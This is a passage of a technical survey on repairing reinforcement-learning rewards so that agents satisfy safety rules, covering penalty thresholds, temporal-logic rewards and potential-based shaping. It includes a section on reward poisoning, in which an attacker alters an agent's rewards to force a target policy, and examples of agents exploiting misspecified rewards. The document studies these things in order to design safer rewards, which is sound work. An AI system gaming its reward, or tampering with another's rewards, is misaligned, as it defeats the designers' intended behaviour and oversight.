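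The surrogate always produces a valid repair, but it can make unnecessary changes. Suppose a state has two actions, both allowed and both worth 6, and the margin is 1. The original problem requires no repair, because the agent complies whichever action it takes. The surrogate requires one action to be worth at least 1 more than the other, so it changes the rewards to 6.5 and 5.5, a change of size 0.71.

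Banihashem and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most

(ε/μ) × √(number of states × number of actions)

where μ is the smallest positive visit frequency of any state under any deterministic policy. With ε = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and 100 state-action pairs, the bound is 100, which is too loose to be informative. It shrinks in proportion to ε, so the surrogate is nearly exact when the designer needs only a tiny margin.

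They also bound the sum of the size of the reward change and w times the loss of score on the original task. Let Δ be the difference in original score between the best policy and the best admissible one. The sum is at least (w + (1 − γ)/2) × Δ and at most (w + 1/μ) × Δ plus the bound above. With w = 1, γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, it lies between 1.05Δ and 101Δ plus the extra term. These limits are far apart, but a designer can learn from the lower one, before any search begins, that the sum will be large for every choice of reward if all admissible policies do much worse on the original task.

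A second pair of bounds uses action values. An admissible policy's loss is the most value its action gives up, compared with the best action, in any state it visits. Δ_Q is the smallest such loss among all admissible policies. The upper bound is (w + √(number of states)) × Δ_Q plus the same extra term. For 25 states and w = 1, the factor multiplying Δ_Q is 6. The QGreedy algorithm efficiently computes Δ_Q and finds a policy that achieves it.

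### Local search and its results

The practical algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, starts with the admissible policy that has the best original score and computes the smallest reward change that would induce it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, beginning where the policy's action gives up the most value. In each state, it temporarily forbids the current action, finds the best remaining admissible policy and computes the smallest reward change that would induce that policy. If the new policy has a better combination of performance and size of reward change, the algorithm adopts it, makes the ban permanent and starts again. It stops when no single ban leads to a better combination.

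Since the algorithm accepts only improvements, its result is never worse than inducing the best admissible policy. The algorithm can still miss a better repair that needs two changes at once.

Banihashem and colleagues tested it in three small navigation environments with w = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In the first, the agent must stay off a cliff edge. In the second, the designer forbids the action that leads to the most valuable goal because an attacker might hack it. In the third, the agent must keep off the grass, even though the original reward favors walking on it. The table gives the size of the reward change minus the original score, so lower is better.

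| Environment | Induce the best admissible policy | Induce QGreedy's policy | Constrain&Optimize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The local search did best or tied for best in each environment. But the comparison is only with simpler methods, so it doesn't show how close the results are to the true minimum.

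Searching for a small reward change can produce a policy that performs the task poorly or not at all. Near the cliff, QGreedy's policy moves back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, which keeps the agent safe but never reaches the goal. In the action-hacking environment, Constrain&Optimize leads the agent to a goal worth 5 although an allowed goal worth 10 exists, because promoting the lesser goal takes a smaller reward change. On the grass map, it also chooses a goal with a lower cumulative reward. In these last two environments, the lesser goal gives a better combined result at w = 1 than the best admissible policy does, because the smaller reward change outweighs the loss of score. A designer who finds that loss unacceptable should set w higher.

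The algorithm needs a table of all states and actions. Banihashem and colleagues leave to future work larger problems, where a learned function replaces the table.

### Reward poisoning

Reward poisoning uses the same mathematics. An attacker who can tamper with an agent's rewards chooses a target policy and looks for the smallest change that makes the agent adopt it, since a small change takes less effort and is harder to notice. Banihashem and colleagues describe their problem as a dual of this one, because their designer steers the agent away from certain actions instead of towards a particular policy.

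A minimal repair is easy for an attacker to undo. In the one-state example, the repaired rewards are 7.67 for each of the two forbidden actions and 8.67 for the allowed one. Raising one forbidden action's reward by 1 and lowering the allowed action's by 1 puts the forbidden action ahead by 1, the same margin the allowed action had. The size of this change is 1.41, compared with 3.56 for the repair. A designer worried about tampering therefore needs a larger margin than one who only wants to avoid ties.

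Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study when an attacker who alters rewards during training can succeed. They consider linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the target policy in nearly every episode while the total size of the attacker's alterations grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

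A convex program finds new reward weights, within a size limit, that give the target action the largest possible lead over every alternative in the states that the target policy visits, while keeping the rewards for the target's own actions the same. If the largest lead is positive, the attack works, because a competent learner soon stops trying the actions whose rewards the attacker has altered, and the attacker then has no more rewards to change. If it is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that even a standard learner with no special defences can't be controlled with so little total change to its rewards.

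Someone repairing a reward can use the same program to test whether penalising other actions is enough to make a chosen policy optimal with the existing features. In the earlier robot example, the only feature is progress, which is 3 for the forbidden route, 2 for the detour and 1 for staying put. Keeping the detour's reward at 2 fixes the feature's weight at 1, so the forbidden route still has a higher reward and the test fails. An environment where poisoning cannot make a safe policy optimal also rules out this kind of repair.

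Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on more complex environments by learning approximate linear features. Attacks were markedly harder in the environments that the test had predicted would resist them. The researchers caution that the prediction applies to the linear approximation and may not hold for the original environment.

They also extend the program from one target policy to a set of permitted actions in each state, which is closer to what a safety rule requires. A single program is enough only if all the candidate policies visit the same states. Otherwise, a reward designed for one policy may lead the agent into states that its inequalities don't cover. The designer then has to list the candidates and solve a separate program for each.

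## Building penalties and rewards directly from the specification

Finding the smallest reward change is hard when many policies comply, so designers often keep the original reward and subtract a fixed penalty each time the agent breaks the rule. This avoids a search over policies, but the penalty must be large enough that the optimal policy never breaks the rule. If the rule requires something to happen eventually or repeatedly, no single step breaks it, so the designer has to reward progress.

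### The smallest sufficient penalty

Suppose a forbidden action earns the agent D more in discounted return than the best allowed action. It leads to a violation with probability p, and the violation comes k steps later. When the agent makes its choice, a penalty M on the violation lowers the forbidden action's value by p × γᵏ × M. The agent therefore prefers the allowed action when

M > D / (p × γᵏ)

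If D = 1 and the violation is certain and immediate, any penalty above 1 is enough. If its probability is only 1%, the penalty must exceed 100. If it also comes 20 steps later and γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 822, because γ²⁰ is about 0.12. With γ = 0.99, the same delay raises the threshold only to about 122.

If the allowed action also carries some risk, p is the difference between the two actions' violation probabilities, provided both violations would come after the same delay. In the earlier choice between routes with risks of 2% and 1%, p is 0.01.

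The designer can reduce k by moving the penalty earlier. If a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, a collision is certain before it happens. Applying the penalty when the collision becomes certain removes most of the discounting. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) recommend that when one state with certain failure leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. However, the designer needs a good model of the car to know which states make a collision certain.

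### Thresholds from worst-case values

A designer rarely knows D, p and k for every tempting violation. Three papers derive penalties from worst-case values instead. They use different notation, but each result has the same form as the formula above.

| Source | Bound on the gain D | Bound on p | Delay k | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massiani and colleagues | Best return on the way to failure, minus the lowest value of any safe state | 1 | Longest time from a doomed state to failure | Deterministic transitions, avoidable failure |
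| Thomas and colleagues | Highest reward until failure, minus the lowest reward for ever | 1 | Longest time to failure | Deterministic transitions, avoidable failure |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Range of rewards × longest expected episode | Smallest difference in risk between policies | No discounting | Violations end the episode |

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that an agent in a doomed state fails within H steps, whatever it does. After a failure, the agent receives −C at every step for ever. They prove that the optimal policy always acts safely if

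C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. C looks small because the agent pays it repeatedly. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, it only has to exceed 0.106, but the equivalent single penalty is C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the single penalty has to exceed about 72.

Their algorithm learns a model of the environment, predicts ten steps ahead and recalculates C from the rewards it has observed. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with γ = 0.99. In three of these tasks, they removed the standard bonus for every step the robot stays upright, because it already encodes much of the safety rule. Thomas and colleagues report returns comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. The proof of safety doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.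 It assumes that the agent plans for the worst outcome possible under its model, but in the experiments they averaged over several learned models because this worked better.

Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty suffices if transitions are deterministic and the time from a doomed state to failure is at most T. Any larger penalty also works, and the resulting policy is the best safe one under the original reward. The threshold grows exponentially with T. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it is away from the far end but gains reward while it falls off the near edge. By their formula, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five.

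The threshold also depends on how the designer wrote the original reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that has to stay at a target height without crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6:

- If the reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty works.
- If the satellite also earns 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect this reward on its way to a crash.
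- If the reward instead charges for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because some safe manoeuvres become so expensive that crashing looks better.

If a penalty has to be very large, the designer can look for rewards that the agent collects once it can no longer avoid violating the specification, or for negative rewards on safe behaviour, and remove them.

### When transitions are random

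Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow random transitions. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of a violation from every state, so the definition still makes sense when no policy can avoid all risk. Their penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

unless the lowest ordinary reward is already more negative than this. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The controllability is the smallest difference in risk between two policies, measured from the state where they differ most. Read literally, it is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which would make the penalty infinite, so the comparison should cover only policies whose risks differ. In the corridor example, the two passages differ in risk by 1.13 percentage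 points, so dividing by controllability multiplies the penalty by about 88.

The formula can give a much larger penalty than necessary. In the paper's main example, every step has a reward of −1. One action leads to an unsafe state with probability q and otherwise to a waiting room, and the other action reverses these probabilities. From the waiting room, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − q at each step. For q = 0.4, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 0.2, so the formula gives a penalty of 10. Comparing the two actions' expected returns shows that any penalty above about 2.7 is enough. For q = 0.9, the formula gives 12.5 and the true threshold is 11.

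The 2023 paper claims that any penalty below the formula's value leads to unsafe behaviour, but the case of q = 0.4 is a counterexample. A later poster, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), drops this claim. It gives lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty and states that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard.

In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty while it learns, using the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far for any state. This treats the controllability as 1, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm when transitions are random. The penalty can also keep growing. If every action from some state leads to a violation, the value of that state falls to minus the penalty. If the highest estimated value is positive, the difference between highest and lowest is then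 larger than the current penalty, so the penalty grows with each further visit.

The method nevertheless worked well in their tests. In one, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. A standard learning algorithm and two constrained ones, set to tolerate no violations, all learned policies that often led to collisions. Adding the estimated penalty to the standard algorithm greatly reduced its failure rate but also lowered its return. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the difference between the highest and lowest values as a general way to set the penalty. It works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

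*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also studies noise. Its agents receive a bonus, called entropy regularisation, for keeping their choice of action random. The paper connects this bonus with safety under disturbances and reports better resilience in its experiments.

### When the penalty is too large

An oversized penalty does no harm if the agent plans perfectly and can avoid violations completely, because the optimal policy never incurs it. But an agent that is still learning does incur it, often many times, before it knows what to avoid. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid world with lava that replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with random ones. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

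One reason for the delay is that the number of trials needed to compare two routes grows with the square of the penalty. Suppose each route has a 1% risk of a violation, and their other rewards differ by 1. With a penalty of 100, a learner has to try each route about 800 times before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error. With a penalty of 1,000, it has to try each about 80,000 times.

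When some risk is unavoidable, an oversized penalty also changes the optimal policy. On the slippery floor, the detour has a 5% risk and staying put has a 2% risk. The robot takes the detour instead of the forbidden route once the penalty exceeds 1.05, but it stays put once the penalty exceeds 33.3. If the specification allows a 10% risk, the designer should choose a penalty between these values, because a larger one minimizes risk only by keeping the robot in place, where it is useless.

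Sometimes no penalty gives the right behaviour. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is and earn nothing, or earn a reward by failing. The specification allows a small risk of failure, and the best policy within that limit fails 10% of the time. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10 the two actions have equal value, so every mixture of them is optimal, including certain failure, and a reward maximiser has no reason to choose the 10% mixture. A penalty is therefore better suited to a rule that allows no violations, or one where some deterministic policy already makes good use of the permitted risk.

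### Rules that no single step breaks

For an "eventually" rule such as F dock, there is no step at which to apply a penalty, because the robot may still dock later. The natural repair is to give a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches the dock. Without discounting, the expected value of this reward equals the probability of docking.

With discounting, the reward no longer measures only the probability of reaching the dock, because earlier arrivals count for more. Suppose a fast route reaches the dock after two steps with probability 0.6, and a slow route reaches it after 20 steps with probability 0.99. With γ = 0.9, the fast route is worth 0.6 × 0.81 ≈ 0.49 and the slow one 0.99 × 0.12 ≈ 0.12, so the robot takes the route that is more likely to fail. The slow route becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.973. Such a threshold exists for any known finite model, but it depends on the transition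 probabilities and would be higher if the slow route were longer.

A patrol is harder because it never ends. The formula G(F A ∧ F B) requires the robot to visit regions A and B again and again. The designer can use a Büchi automaton, in which a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton's state records which region the robot has to visit next, and the robot passes through an accepting state each time it completes a round. In the product MDP, the designer gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state.

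A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets, each made up of a good set and a bad set. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Kantaros (2022), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, uses a positive reward for good states, a negative reward for bad states, and a zero or slightly negative reward elsewhere.

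Adding up such rewards can fail to distinguish visiting a state often from returning to it for ever. Suppose good and bad states are worth 1 and −1. A loop that visits two good states and then a bad one earns 1 every three steps, although it breaks the rule by returning to the bad state for ever. A loop that visits one good state every ten steps and no bad ones satisfies the rule but earns less. A larger penalty for bad states would correct this case. However, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that when there are several Rabin pairs, learning from Rabin-based rewards may fail to find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one, even when one exists.

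### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward on each of its transitions, so the same event can earn different rewards at different stages of a task. A delivery robot's machine might have three states: no parcel, carrying a parcel, and delivered. It could give a reward of 1 for picking up the parcel and 1 for delivering it, but nothing for visiting the delivery point empty-handed. Since the machine's current state is part of the product MDP's state, ordinary learning algorithms can use these rewards.

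Rewards for intermediate steps help the agent to learn, but they can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can choose between two parcels. It always picks up the near one but delivers it only 60% of the time. It picks up the far one 70% of the time and then always delivers it. The far parcel is more likely to be delivered, but with a reward of 1 for each completed stage and no discounting, the near parcel has an expected reward of 1.6 and the far one 1.4. Kantaros warns of this problem and adds that users often have to divide the task into stages by hand.

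His own method changes how the agent explores but not the reward, so the optimal policy stays the same. It counts how many automaton transitions separate each memory state from an accepting one, and makes the agent more likely to try actions that reduce this number. In his experiments, the agent needed fewer samples than agents using three common exploration strategies.

### When more reward means less satisfaction

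The simple reward for accepting states can favour the wrong policy even when γ is close to 1. For example, a reliable patrol always succeeds and completes a round every ten steps, while a risky patrol gets stuck at the start half the time and otherwise completes a round every two steps.

| Measure | Reliable patrol | Risky patrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 1 | 0.5 |
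| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.54 | 2.13 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 9.5 | 24.6 |
| Average reward per step | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reward discounted per round, γ = 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Most of these measures favour the risky patrol because they count how often the robot completes a round, while the formula requires only that it never stops doing so. The last row uses eventual discounting, which lowers the reward after each visit to an accepting state, regardless of the time between visits. Speed therefore has no effect, and the reliable patrol scores twice as much as the risky one.

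Eventual discounting still needs a suitable discount factor. A robot that completes 20 rounds and then always breaks down never satisfies the formula, but with a factor of 0.9 it scores 7.9. A robot that gets stuck at the start 20% of the time and otherwise patrols forever scores only 7.2. Raising the factor to 0.99 corrects the order, because the first robot then scores 18 and the second 79, but a robot that broke down after several hundred rounds would still score higher than the second.

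### Why no general guarantee exists

This pattern reflects a theorem in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) that no robust translation can turn every LTL formula into discounted rewards. The reason is that a tiny change in the transition probabilities can change whether a policy satisfies an LTL formula, but changes the discounted return only slightly.

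Suppose a robot must never enter the forbidden zone and can choose between two parking spots. The first is safe, but at the second the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into the zone at each step. Over an infinite run, it is certain to slide eventually, so the probability of satisfying the rule is 1 at the first spot and 0 at the second. Yet with γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty at the second spot is only about one ten-thousandth of the full penalty, so a small advantage in the original reward would lead the robot to choose that spot. A larger penalty would fix this case, but it would still be too small if the chance of sliding were low enough.

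The same example shows why learning is hard. A common standard for learning algorithms, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), requires the algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that the designer can calculate in advance from quantities such as the number of states and the desired accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of sliding is below one in a million, the robot would have to park for about three million steps without sliding. It could never show that the chance is zero, so no sample size calculated in advance is enough for every environment.

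Alur and colleagues prove that some LTL formulas have no PAC learning algorithm. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. This excludes both "never enter the zone" and "eventually reach the dock".

These theorems matter less to a designer who already has a reliable model. Such a designer knows which transitions are impossible, can compute the best policy in the product MDP, and can choose rewards that make it optimal there. The theorems apply when an agent must learn the transitions from experience, or when a designer wants one method for constructing rewards that works in every environment.

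### Ways round the limits

The most direct remedy is to add a deadline. F≤10 dock is true or false after ten steps, so the designer can charge a penalty at step ten if the robot hasn't docked, and the formula for the smallest sufficient penalty applies again. With γ = 0.9, the delay multiplies that penalty by at most 2.9. The state then has to include the time, and the designer has to choose the deadline carefully, because a ten-step limit would rule out the slow route to the dock, which takes 20 steps but succeeds 99% of the time.

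Extra knowledge about the environment can also restore a guarantee. Alur and colleagues mention a PAC algorithm that works for LTL if the learner knows in advance which transitions have nonzero probability. With this knowledge, the robot in the parking example could work out which spot is perfectly safe. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents another positive result, which doesn't contradict the earlier theorems because a sample bound can depend on more than the size of the MDP and the desired accuracy. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a class of continuous objectives that an agent can learn. An objective is continuous if two trajectories that agree for long enough always have nearly the same value. Discounted return has this property, but "never enter the zone" does not, since a single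 late entry changes its value from true to false.

A weaker aim is to find the best policy eventually, with no guarantee of how long it will take. In 2021, Alur and colleagues called it an open question whether any algorithm could do this for LTL without extra information about the MDP. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) answered yes in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*. They use a reward machine to translate the formula into rewards whose long-run average is highest for the policies most likely to satisfy it. The machine needs its own memory, because a plain reward for accepting states would favour the risky patrol under the long-run average too. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1.

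Even with the right objective, an agent may never come across the reward. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, train agents on a weighted sum of an ordinary reward and an LTL reward with eventual discounting. They prove that the LTL reward takes priority if its weight exceeds

(r_max − r_min) / (ε × (1 − γ))

where ε is a lower bound on how far any policy that falls short of the best LTL score falls short of it. This is again the largest possible gain divided by the smallest possible loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the weight has to exceed 1,000. Designers usually don't know ε, so Shah and colleagues treat the weight as a setting to tune.

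The guarantee concerns the optimal policy, which a learning agent may not find. In one of the paper's environments, the agent has to visit red, green and yellow regions repeatedly while avoiding blue ones, and some small purple regions give an ordinary reward. The LTL reward arrives only after a full round. The agent discovers the purple regions much sooner, and in the paper's example it learned to collect their reward and ignored the formula.

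Shah and colleagues' remedy, CyclER, first lists the shortest loops through the automaton that return to an accepting state. After each episode, it works out how far the agent progressed along each loop and rewards the steps along the one where the agent got furthest. Choosing the loop afterwards matters because some loops are physically impossible, such as one in this environment that would require the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at the same time. In three continuous control tasks, CyclER was better than earlier reward-shaping methods at finding policies that satisfied the formula and earned a high ordinary reward.

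With a known model, a designer can avoid translating the formula into rewards. Kalagarla and colleagues write both goals, satisfying the formula and earning reward, as constraints on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. A mixed integer program then finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one and has the highest discounted reward among such policies. They applied the method to two robot motion-planning problems. The program returns a policy but no repaired reward, so a designer who wants to train another agent to behave the same way still has to find a reward that makes this policy optimal.

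## How reward shaping differs from reward repair

CyclER is one of many reward shaping methods, which add rewards to help an agent learn. The best-known form of shaping, from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whereas a repair has to change them.

### The shaping theorem

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

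F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues prove that the same policies are optimal with and without this term, whatever the potentials and the transition probabilities. A short proof adds up the terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that follows it, and the same happens at every later state, so the sum is

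γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the process never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Shaping then changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. This holds even when transitions are random, so the value of every policy from a state s changes by −Φ(s). Optimal policies therefore stay optimal, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

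If the process does end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent's actions can affect it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end an episode at one goal for a reward of 0 or at another for a reward of 100. If the first goal has a potential of 1,000, the second 10, and the starting state 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the goal with a reward of 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

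The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. If a time limit ends an episode, its last state counts as terminal for that episode but can keep its usual potential in others. Grześ notes that setting the last shaping reward to zero, as he had suggested in earlier work, is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same problem.

### Shaping and repairing the three-route example

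Returns in the three-route example are undiscounted, so γ = 1. If the designer gives the starting state a potential of 5 and every end state a potential of 0, shaping adds 0 − 5 = −5 to each route's return. The table compares this with a repair that lowers only the forbidden route's return, by 1.5.

| Route | Original return | After shaping | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the forbidden zone | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
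| Detour | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Staying put | 1 | −4 | 1 |

After shaping, the forbidden route's return is still 1 higher than the detour's. A robot that follows the maximum-entropy model also behaves as before, because all three returns have fallen by the same amount. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping also leaves the causal-entropy policy unchanged, so the result extends to randomised policies in environments with random transitions.

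Reward shaping never changes the set of optimal policies, so a shaping term can't repair a reward. This is true even if a compliant policy and a violating one are tied for best. The repair would then only have to break the tie, but doing so would still change the set of optimal policies.

The size of a change to the reward does not indicate its effect on behavior. The squared changes to the returns sum to 75 for the shaping term and 2.25 for the repair, yet only the repair changes what the robot does. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) correct for this when comparing reward functions by splitting each reward into a shaping part and a remainder. They show that rewards that differ only by shaping have the same remainder.

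The condition on terminal states is essential. If the end of the forbidden route had a potential of −1.5 and all other states had a potential of 0, the shaping formula would lower that route's return by 1.5 and leave the others unchanged, just as the repair does. A designer who finds a potential function in existing code should therefore check its values at the end states before assuming it is harmless.

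### Why a low potential cannot act as a penalty

A designer cannot discourage violations by giving them a low potential, because later shaping terms cancel the penalty. Suppose that, in the product MDP, every state whose memory is "violated" has a potential of −10, all other states have a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The step that breaks the rule then receives a shaping term of 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Every later step receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and these later terms, discounted from the time of the violation, add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

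If the episode ends one step after the violation, the robot recovers the shaping penalty in that step. Moving from a potential of −10 to a terminal potential of 0 earns the robot 10, which is worth 9 when discounted by one step. An ordinary penalty works because the robot never recovers it.

### Additions that are not potential-based

Ng and colleagues also prove that potential-based terms are the only additions that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. Any other addition can make a suboptimal policy optimal for some combination of transitions and original rewards.

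The original proof allows for environments in which any state can lead to any other. Designers usually know that some transitions are impossible, for example that a robot can't jump across a grid. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds when these transitions are ruled out, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them.

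Designers usually repair a reward for one particular MDP, where the converse is less informative. Skalse and colleagues show that many changes besides potential-based shaping also preserve the optimal policies of a single known MDP. For instance, lowering the forbidden route's return by 0.5, to 2.5, is not potential-based, but the route is still the best. So a change that isn't a shaping term may still fail to repair the reward, and the designer has to check the new optimal policy against the rule.

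### How shaping helps an agent learn

Suppose a robot receives a reward only when it reaches a dock 20 steps away. Until it gets there by chance, it has no information about which moves were good. If the potential rises as the robot approaches the dock, every step gives it some feedback. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

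Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides about the 1999 paper, describes one of its experiments. An agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The state records how many flags the agent has collected, much as a product MDP records progress through a rule. The potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of how many steps the agent would need to reach the goal directly. For a given t, the potential rises from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four, so it increases with each flag the agent collects.

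Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a shaping term based on such a potential has the same effect as starting with estimates that are higher by Φ(s).

For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot moves from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 3, with no ordinary reward. A learner whose estimates all start at 0 receives a shaping term of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, which is also the error it uses to correct its estimate. A learner without shaping, whose estimates for the two states start at 2 and 3, has the same error, 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The two learners make the same corrections throughout. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates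 within a state, as they do in most common methods.

If the learner stores its estimates in a table, the designer can therefore skip shaping and set the initial estimates directly. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful in continuous state spaces, where there is no table to fill in. He also warns that a poor potential can slow learning, because an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need exponentially many steps to find a goal.

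Even an ideal potential can help little if the starting estimates are wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the true optimal value of each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of 0, and worse actions have negative values. If all estimates start at 0, trying the best action leaves its estimate at 0, the same as for untried actions. If they start slightly below 0, the best action's estimate rises above those of untried actions as soon as the agent tries it.

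### Repair first, then shape

Shaping is useful after a repair because repaired rewards are often sparse. A penalty arrives only when the robot breaks the rule, and a reward for satisfying an "eventually" rule arrives only at the end. Once the designer has a repaired reward R′ whose optimal policy complies, the agent can train on

R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the optimal policy will still comply. For the rule against entering the zone, the potential could fall as the robot approaches the zone. The robot then receives a warning before it breaks the rule and gets the lost reward back when it moves away.

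The designer should choose the potential with the repaired reward in mind. The value function of the original reward would be a poor choice, because it is high in states close to a profitable violation. It wouldn't change the optimal policy, but early in training it would steer the robot towards the behaviour the repair is meant to remove. The potential doesn't have to be right from the start, however. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier result that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training.

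Shaping doesn't make a minimal repair more robust. It lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so if the repair made the safe action better by 0.1, that action is still better by 0.1 after shaping.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to complete three subtasks in order to satisfy a temporal-logic specification. Shaping rewards guided the agent through the corresponding stages of the automaton, and learning converged in 75 episodes. After the same number of episodes without shaping, the average probability of satisfying the specification was only 5.67%. The unshaped learner eventually reached a similar maximum but needed many more episodes. We would expect this pattern when shaping changes the speed of learning but not the optimal policy, although the result comes from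 a single task.

Shaping can also make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents under safety rules, tested a potential based on the number of automaton transitions between the current memory state and a target state. This potential made learning slightly unstable and the result suboptimal with the paper's own model-free algorithm. Another algorithm learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A shaping method based on cycles improved both algorithms. The theorem applies to optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one in the time available.

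### Looser uses of the word "shaping"

Many researchers use "shaping" for any reward they add to guide learning, including rewards that change the optimal policy. In 1998, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states leading to a goal. The move that reaches the goal has a reward of 100, and every other move has a reward of −1. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move, a step forward and a step back total 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does best to go back and forth for ever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step forward still gives 2 but the step back gives −4. The two steps then total −2, as they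 did originally.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* uses "direct reward shaping" to mean adding Φ itself at each step, rather than the change in Φ. In their car repair, Ghosh and colleagues do this by raising the weight on distance from danger from 0.29 to 0.39, which adds 0.1 × distance to the reward in every state. If they had used 0.1 × distance as a potential and met the condition on terminal states, the optimal policy would still have driven into the van.

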